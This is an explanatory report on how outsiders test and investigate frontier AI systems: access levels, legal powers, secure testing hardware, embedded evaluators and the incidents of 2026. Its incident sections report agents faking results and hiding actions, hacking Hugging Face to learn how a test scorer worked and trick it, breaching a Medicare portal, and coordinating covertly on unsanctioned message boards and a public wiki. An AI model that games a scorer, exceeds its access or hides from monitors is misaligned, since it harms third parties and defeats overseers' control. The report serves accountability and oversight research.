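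Charnock and colleagues think AL1 suits minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 suits large jumps in ability, and AL3 suits release decisions that depend on the results. They believe developers could offer AL2 today without seriously endangering their secrets. Companies have already provided many parts of AL2 separately, including further training, word probabilities and details of filters.

Their description of AL1 is less consistent. They say that evaluators at this level have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but they also give evaluators at least 20 business days. By that minimum, most of the tests in the earlier table fell short of even the lowest level. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release.

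Access, time and documentation can make up for one another only to some extent. An evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer repeated attempts for a precise estimate, so better access can save time. But no amount of time or documentation makes a well-hidden backdoor easy to find through conversation alone. An evaluator who gets hundreds of pages of internal reports three days before the deadline probably can't use them.

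Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public documents, so they may have missed access that companies gave privately. They also matched the levels to the European code's three standards of "appropriate" access, but this is their interpretation, since the code does not name the levels.

### What governments can compel

AISI and CAISI rely mainly on developers' consent to test models before release. If OpenAI ended its agreements with them, they could test its next model as customers, after release and with the safeguards on. The institutes have some bargaining power because companies value their expertise and approval. But a company that expects a bad result has a reason to offer less time or a narrower test.

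The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or by other technical means. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

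These powers are better for investigating a model than for getting an early warning. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission can do much less to investigate a model that a developer keeps for its own staff or offers only in other countries. Even with a legal right to access a model, the Commission also needs people who can run difficult tests.

The code of practice is meant to bring in outside evaluators earlier. Developers that sign it commit to giving them appropriate access, information, staff and time. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least black-box access before release, along with access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. But the wording is open to dispute, and a company may argue that a shorter test was appropriate for its model.

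California's SB-53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to report to what extent they used outside evaluators, and to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. As enacted in 2025, it does not itself require a company to give outside evaluators access, so a company can comply by truthfully reporting that few outsiders tested its model.

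The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary. American companies' strongest legal duty to open a model to inspection therefore comes from European law. The institutes with the most experience of testing these models, in London and Washington, work largely by agreement with the developers.

### Why developers set limits

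A frontier model's weights are worth a great deal of money, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers of outside testing into seven kinds. An evaluator, or someone who hacks one, could

- steal the model,
- reconstruct its abilities from its answers,
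- tamper with it,
- learn how to get past its safeguards,
- expose secrets by accident,
- lose passwords to an attacker, or
- keep access after the test has ended.

The report, from the British defence institute RUSI, roughly rates the severity of each of these dangers under six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing equipment, and suggests protections. This is more useful than a general warning about security, because a developer can see which protections a particular test needs. The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier companies, and not from counts of actual leaks. Google supported the project. The report leaves out testing by government regulators, so its ratings may not apply there.

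Some of the dangers are real even without theft. Other researchers have shown that the word probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone with a version of a model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think contracts, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file can reduce most of these risks.

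Training data and conversation records may contain personal information that users have not agreed to let outsiders read. Evaluators often don't need to read it. To learn how much of the training data concerns dangerous biology, they can ask for proportions or run approved searches that return only totals. Checking an individual case of misuse is harder, since the evaluator may have to read what the user wrote.

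Tests can also harm people who have nothing to do with the developer or the tester. AISI paused some testing in August 2026 because of an incident involving a hacking challenge that it had run 122 times with live internet access. It found that in 10 of the runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took two. OpenAI explains that AISI had provided internet access so that agents could download tools and work more like a human attacker, and had disabled the classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability.

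Those conditions made the test more informative and more dangerous. The incident is a good reason to require any tester who gets a model without its safeguards to use secure facilities and live monitoring. But it does little to justify keeping such tests inside the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents in their own evaluations that summer.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that, for security, assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and developers should protect training data and weights. But the developer usually decides what is necessary, and a tester looking for an unexpected fault can't always say in advance which information will reveal it. In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, all three teams that found the hidden objective had the training data, which a developer applying the Forum's rule strictly might have withheld.

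### Testing a model without taking it away

Developers can allow deeper tests without sending anyone their weights. One simple arrangement is a secure room at the company. Evaluators leave their own devices outside, read documents or run experiments on the company's machines, and take away only what both sides have approved. Banks and drug companies already receive inspectors under comparable rules. But evaluators have to trust the company's machines, and the company may be able to watch every test.

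AISI and the developers each have information they want to keep from the other. AISI asks companies not to log its tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to answer them well.

Confidential computing is meant to solve this problem. It uses processors that keep part of their memory encrypted while they work, so that even the machine's owner can't read that part.

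1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will carry out the test, and both inspect it.
2. A server loads the program into the protected part of its memory.
3. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of the program. Both sides check that it matches the program they agreed on.
4. If it matches, the developer sends the key that unlocks the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the key that unlocks its questions. Both keys work only inside the protected memory.
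5. The program runs the test and sends out the results, and nothing else leaves.

The last step is the hardest to get right, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes two additions to make it safe. One is a standard interface that lets the evaluator request certain measurements of the model's internal activity without seeing the weights. The other is a controlled exit that limits what the evaluator can take out, because an evaluator with unlimited measurements might use them to rebuild part of the model.

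With this arrangement, an evaluator could run a deception probe on a closed model and receive its score without having a copy of the model. It could also help against a developer that secretly substitutes answers. Goyal and colleagues found that careful substitution was hard to detect from outputs alone, no matter how many an auditor collected. If the processor also produces a fingerprint of the weights, the auditor at least knows that every answer came from the same model.

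The auditor would not know whether customers get the tested model. To show that they do, the developer would have to publish the fingerprint and prove that its ordinary servers run the same weights, which is a much larger job than securing one test. The arrangement also would not reveal a second model that the developer had never mentioned.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says the underlying hardware is ready for use, but the parts specific to evaluation still need to be built and tested. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious about secure computing in general. They think it must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate, and they note that some current systems require all parties to be online at once. The two views may be compatible, since a chip can protect a program reliably before anyone has found a convenient way to use it to examine a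 huge model.

Nobody yet knows how much useful evidence would get through the controlled exit. A strict limit on what leaves protects the developer but may remove the odd detail that would have led an investigator to a fault. Evaluators who wanted to bring out hidden abilities would also need to train the model inside the protected memory, which takes more computing power than reading its internal activity.

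As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest levels of assurance out of reach for now. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. To do so, the auditor would have to check the company's organisation and records as well as its model.

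Longer tests require none of this technology. A developer can give AISI four weeks instead of three days by sharing the model earlier or releasing it later. The developer may lose sales or its lead over a competitor, but the weights are at no greater risk than in a shorter test, provided the tester keeps its access secure for the extra weeks.

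## Investigations by outsiders inside the companies

Tests before release cover models that a company plans to offer to others. During 2026, several developers also let outsiders try some of their internal models and read some of the records of what those models had done.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was the widest of these exercises, and it assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

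According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR describes the companies' contributions in the same general terms and tried not to invite comparisons, so its summary doesn't show whether one company was more open than the others. METR also used findings from a separate exercise at Anthropic, proposed by an Anthropic employee, in which an embedded red team looked for weaknesses.

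METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report with the information it was allowed to use. The companies received a draft a week before publication. They could point out errors but had no right to approve the text.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of any such deployments to increase substantially within months.

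The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or hiding what they had done. METR (2026) explains in a June progress report that the incidents came from its own tests, private reports from companies, and public documents such as system cards. Anyone could have collected the public incidents, but METR needed the companies' consent to get the private ones and to see the reasoning of models that nobody outside the companies could use.

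### What METR gave up to get in

METR says that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The four companies that METR names stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then dropped out. METR also wrote its private reports knowing that an unhappy company could still withdraw.

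The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the public report does not mark where they were.

METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It attributes these omissions to its need for good relationships with the companies, though any careful editor might have made the same cuts. The same need gave it a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but these pressures all favor the companies, so if the report is wrong about them, it is more likely to be too kind than too harsh.

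These terms were still better than the earlier ones, under which METR had to submit some reports for approval. But when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, after the pilot, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the account. METR has since listed a second risk assessment exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

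### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to assess how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, went to OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of their report, says that they spent six days at OpenAI in total.

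Goyal and colleagues report that the three investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand with OpenAI, that they could not query the main model involved in the attack, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Goyal and colleagues give no reason why the investigators could not query the model. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI also decided which dates counted as part of the incident, 7 to 13 July.

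Reuters reports that the investigation was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Reuters doesn't say why the first set had gaps, and the cause may have been innocent. But if OpenAI had held the investigators to two days, they would have had to base their report on a less complete record.

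The three investigators could not read everything in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material. They warned that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and Greenblatt later said that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong. Mother Jones quotes both statements. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to treat its commentary with care, but here it is quoting the investigators on their own work.

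The investigation still established facts that outsiders could not have worked out. For example, Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be working separately, had used an unsanctioned message board. Hugging Face could study what the attackers did on its own servers, but OpenAI held the transcripts containing the agents' reasoning.

METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They also worried about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident, and said this shaped some of their decisions about what to write and redact. The worry is reasonable, since a harsh first report might have made developers unwilling to allow another, but it means that what readers were told depended partly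 on how developers might react.

### What a full investigation would need

METR had published a proposal for how investigations should be done before its staff went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would lead the work, or at least review it in depth, and would try to answer two sets of questions.

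METR would want to know which models took part in the incident and under what safeguards, how their reasoning changed during it, whether they tried to deceive people or colluded with one another, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also ask about causes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with what caused it.

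To answer these questions, METR says that investigators need to be able to

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations,
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened,
- interview staff, and
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count similar incidents during training.

In an even more thorough investigation, the developer would retrain a model without certain parts of its data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR thinks all this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

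The six-day investigation at OpenAI fits that description of a first inquiry. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not test how far it would go in different circumstances. Reuters reports that they received transcripts but does not mention training data, which they would have had little time to search in six days. The public therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about why they did it or whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent it from happening again.

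### A second pilot at OpenAI

At about the same time, METR and Redwood were trying out a longer arrangement with OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices, which "never left the premises".

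Outside investigators found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The public learned of this in late October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The public received less detail from this exercise than from the other two, although the investigators had deeper access.

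There is a decent argument for the redaction, since a full public account of flaws in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them. Security researchers often hold back details for the same reason. But it doesn't explain why the evaluators could not at least say that something had been redacted.

### The promises of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, whose staff would work inside the company for a time with access to internal material. Anthropic made its pledge first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September with a promise of "employee-like access".

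In mid-September, Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the evaluators will have employee-like access. It also reports that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic, promoting the company's tools to other firms. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions about this, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that do not mention the potential conflict.

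This conflict is more direct than METR's. A damaging report by Faculty could hurt sales of a product that its owner helps to promote. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free usage of them. METR has acknowledged that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them.

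Evaluators with no such ties are hard to find. NPR quotes an estimate that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people with the right skills have usually had some contact with the companies at some point.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Publication was harder to agree on than access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

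The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets, but it would also stop the few people who understand one company's systems from comparing them with another's.

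The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a new training method makes a model much better at long tasks but also teaches it to cheat. An evaluator could hardly explain the cheating without describing some of the method, and the company would have a legitimate reason to want that description removed. So even if everyone acts in good faith, a rule that lets companies redact confidential information may remove some of the most important findings.

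Anthropic told Reuters that the account of companies seeking control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With firms it had not worked with before, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. The right to approve reports is editorial control, even if it is temporary, and it applies to the evaluators with the least experience of standing up to the company.

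OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and to let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms of the July and August pilot differed from that practice.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for this work. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

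### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. How much an embedded evaluator learns depends on how freely employees talk, so the reasons for the dismissals matter to outside investigations as well as to the three researchers.

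OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a statement on 9 October that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives the statement in full.

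The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote in a post that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

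In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators. The letter also says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Both sides describe a dispute about contact with outsiders. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the case concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The two sides disagree about whether that contact broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the firings. OpenAI says it also found a further breach, which may be serious, but outsiders can't judge it because OpenAI has not described it.

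Wang warned that colleagues would now conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An employee who knows only what the company has published can't tell exactly what the three did wrong, so the safe response is to tell evaluators less.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit AI research organisation, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

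thezvi, a newsletter that follows AI closely, quotes the announcements at length. The table draws on those quotations and on press reports, and adds what Anthropic, NPR and Reuters had said about Faculty by October. METR's work centres on a run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication | Funding and ties |
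|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | "Employee-like", with details unsettled | Unsettled; Anthropic reserves approval of reports by evaluators new to it | Owner Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Not reported | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts, and monitoring records, all from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Takes no payment; accepts access and free usage |
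| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Payment not reported |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | No public results about internal-only models | Non-profit; payment not reported |
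| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | A company that reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI |

Of these assignments, Apollo's comes closest to the questions that outsiders find hardest to answer. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Nobody could check the third claim from outside, because it concerns what models have done inside the company.

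For the first stage, Apollo's access includes OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. If Apollo saw only flagged behaviour, it could check whether OpenAI had interpreted that behaviour correctly, but not find what the monitors had missed. METR's agreement is better in this respect because it explicitly covers failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have overlooked, and METR can set its own priorities within that one training run.

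Apollo's publication terms are the most carefully drafted. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers would then at least know where the gap was. Transluce's terms leave a bigger gap, since it can study some unreleased models but cannot tell the public what it found about those that stay internal.

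Goodfire's agreement has a different purpose. The main readers of the results will be OpenAI's own researchers, who want help making their models safer. Helping them is worthwhile, but thezvi reasonably compares it to contract work.

### How this compares with an employee's access

None of the four evaluators at OpenAI can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

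OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Korbak was not persuaded and called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

"Employee-level access" is a loose standard, since most employees of a large company can't see everything either. In October, METR offered a more precise one, under which evaluators experimenting on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. A narrow assignment can meet this standard if the evaluator can investigate the question as freely as an employee could. The November terms don't meet it, because OpenAI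 limits in advance which models, records and people the evaluator may consult. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can refuse Apollo information because of technical difficulty, security risks or the protection of intellectual property.

The limits on scope may matter even more. METR has proposed three kinds of assessment, which would examine

- a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misbehaviour,
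- whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and
- how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example, but got one training run instead. The second proposal may still go ahead in part, if OpenAI and METR agree on the monitoring study. The announced assignments don't cover the third, and outsiders have little information on its subject beyond what companies publish about themselves. thezvi adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

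### From the developer's word to the developer's permission

Access inside the companies let METR and its partners read the reasoning of models that were not on sale, learn of incidents that companies had not published, and find flaws in a monitoring system that customers will never use. The public previously had only the developer's word on these subjects, or nothing. It now has accounts from outsiders who looked for themselves and whose reputations would suffer if they were wrong.

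But in each case the developer decided whether to let the evaluators in, and had a large say in what they could examine and for how long. Readers no longer have to take the developer's word on the matters the evaluators could examine, but they still depend on it for everything else. They might not notice this if a well-conducted study of one training run left them with a good impression of the whole company.

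Embedded work is also hard to repeat. A reader who doubts METR's account of the Hugging Face attack has no second set of transcripts to consult, whereas anyone who doubted CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 could download the model and run more tests. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger body of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. The public needs both, because outside auditors can keep investigating a released model after its developer has stopped inviting embedded evaluators.

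Outside evaluators have some bargaining power with the companies. OpenAI extended the Hugging Face investigation from two days to six, and Anthropic seems to have softened its position on publication within days. A company that wants credit for an independent review also needs an evaluator that people trust, and few exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, therefore overstated things a little when he told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". But they do have more of it, because an evaluator that refuses poor terms loses its only access to the evidence, while the company loses some good publicity.

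Under embedded evaluation as practised in 2026, the public mostly depends on the developer's permission rather than its word. This is an improvement, but how much it helps depends on whether outsiders can see when the developer refuses. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers can draw their own conclusions. But if a company had left METR's spring pilot halfway through, nobody outside would have known.

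## Who found out first when something went wrong

Incidents give outsiders evidence about AI risk that no developer agreed to provide. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, somebody has to notice the harm (detection) and somebody has to establish which AI system caused it and why (attribution). By late 2026, there had been enough incidents to compare who did each and how late they did it.

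### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, detected the attack on its servers without help. OpenAI's agents carried out the main intrusion from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and its alarm system, which uses AI to sort real signals from noise, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events and could tell that AI agents were behind them, but it did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether that model was open or closed.

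Hugging Face first tried to use closed commercial models to analyse the attack records, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

OpenAI had the first signs about six weeks before the attack, but nobody with the authority to act had connected them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an unauthorised message board but decided the evaluation could continue. Another team had seen an agent using the board about a month earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July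 did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

Hugging Face had found, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems led its investigators to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

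It took longer to find out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced its role on 21 July that the models had broken in to obtain the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood Research later studied about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, on terms agreed with OpenAI, and reached a different explanation. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's August account largely agrees. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, and OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about.

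Even OpenAI, which had all the transcripts, gave an incomplete explanation at first. A fuller one appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the main intrusion began.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into one of its statistics portals. The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time (18 June UTC) and retrieved some non-public data. The Australian government says the data included no personal information.

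Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events after the breach from emails and text messages that the government later released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

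The Australian government also took some time to disclose the breach. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The request was understandable, because the agency was still checking its logs and fixing the portal, but by then the public was waiting for the government as well as OpenAI to disclose the breach. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and the prime minister announced it in late September, about 14 weeks after it happened.

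OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected, and accepted that waiting was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

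Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but needed OpenAI to identify the attacker. Services Australia needed OpenAI to tell it that an attack had happened. This was partly within the agency's control, since better monitoring of its portal might have detected the attack. OpenAI's Kwon gave Australian organisations the sensible advice to invest more in protecting their websites, although it was his own company's agent that had broken in.

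OpenAI could also have avoided much of the delay. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during training and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### Tests that reached other companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April. About a week after Anthropic's announcement, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company.

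Google's case took longer to come out. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a cyber test in May, and Google disclosed this in September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The evaluator Irregular was running the tests for both Google and Meta, so it could also have known that something had gone wrong, but the public learned of it from the developers.

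Google's delay could mean that it had known since May and kept quiet, or that it checked its records properly only when the newspaper called. A duty to disclose would help in the first case but not in the second, where the company would first have to do that check.

### What outsiders found by searching

Outsiders identified some incidents themselves. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes one on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. AI agents began posting there on 24 May and used it to exchange answers to tasks. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the posts as spam. The agents kept going, made about 13,000 edits in a week, and mostly stopped on 22 June.

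Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August, while searching for agents operating where they should not. They and two colleagues published their findings on 4 September. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* reports that about half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and that server logs pointed to Microsoft cloud services, which OpenAI uses.

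Anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher", so this evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI settled the matter a day later by acknowledging the "wiki incident", according to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected*. Because the agents had written to one another in public, the researchers could see much of what the agents were trying to do, which usually requires the developer's transcripts. The researchers also published the posts, so others could check their work.

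It is less clear when OpenAI found out. According to Eastern Eye, Reuters reported that officials had known for weeks before the researchers published. Digital Trends' *Another can of worms opens about AI agents going rogue* says OpenAI cut off the agents' access after noticing unusual traffic. If that is why the posts stopped on 22 June, somebody at OpenAI knew something was wrong 74 days before the public did, but may not have known that the agents had built a message board.

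Transluce found traces of other agents in public web archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website, including one simple hacking attempt that failed. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai". Nearly all of those matched a question about school statistics in a public test of web research, so the agents had probably been told to look up information, not to hack the website.

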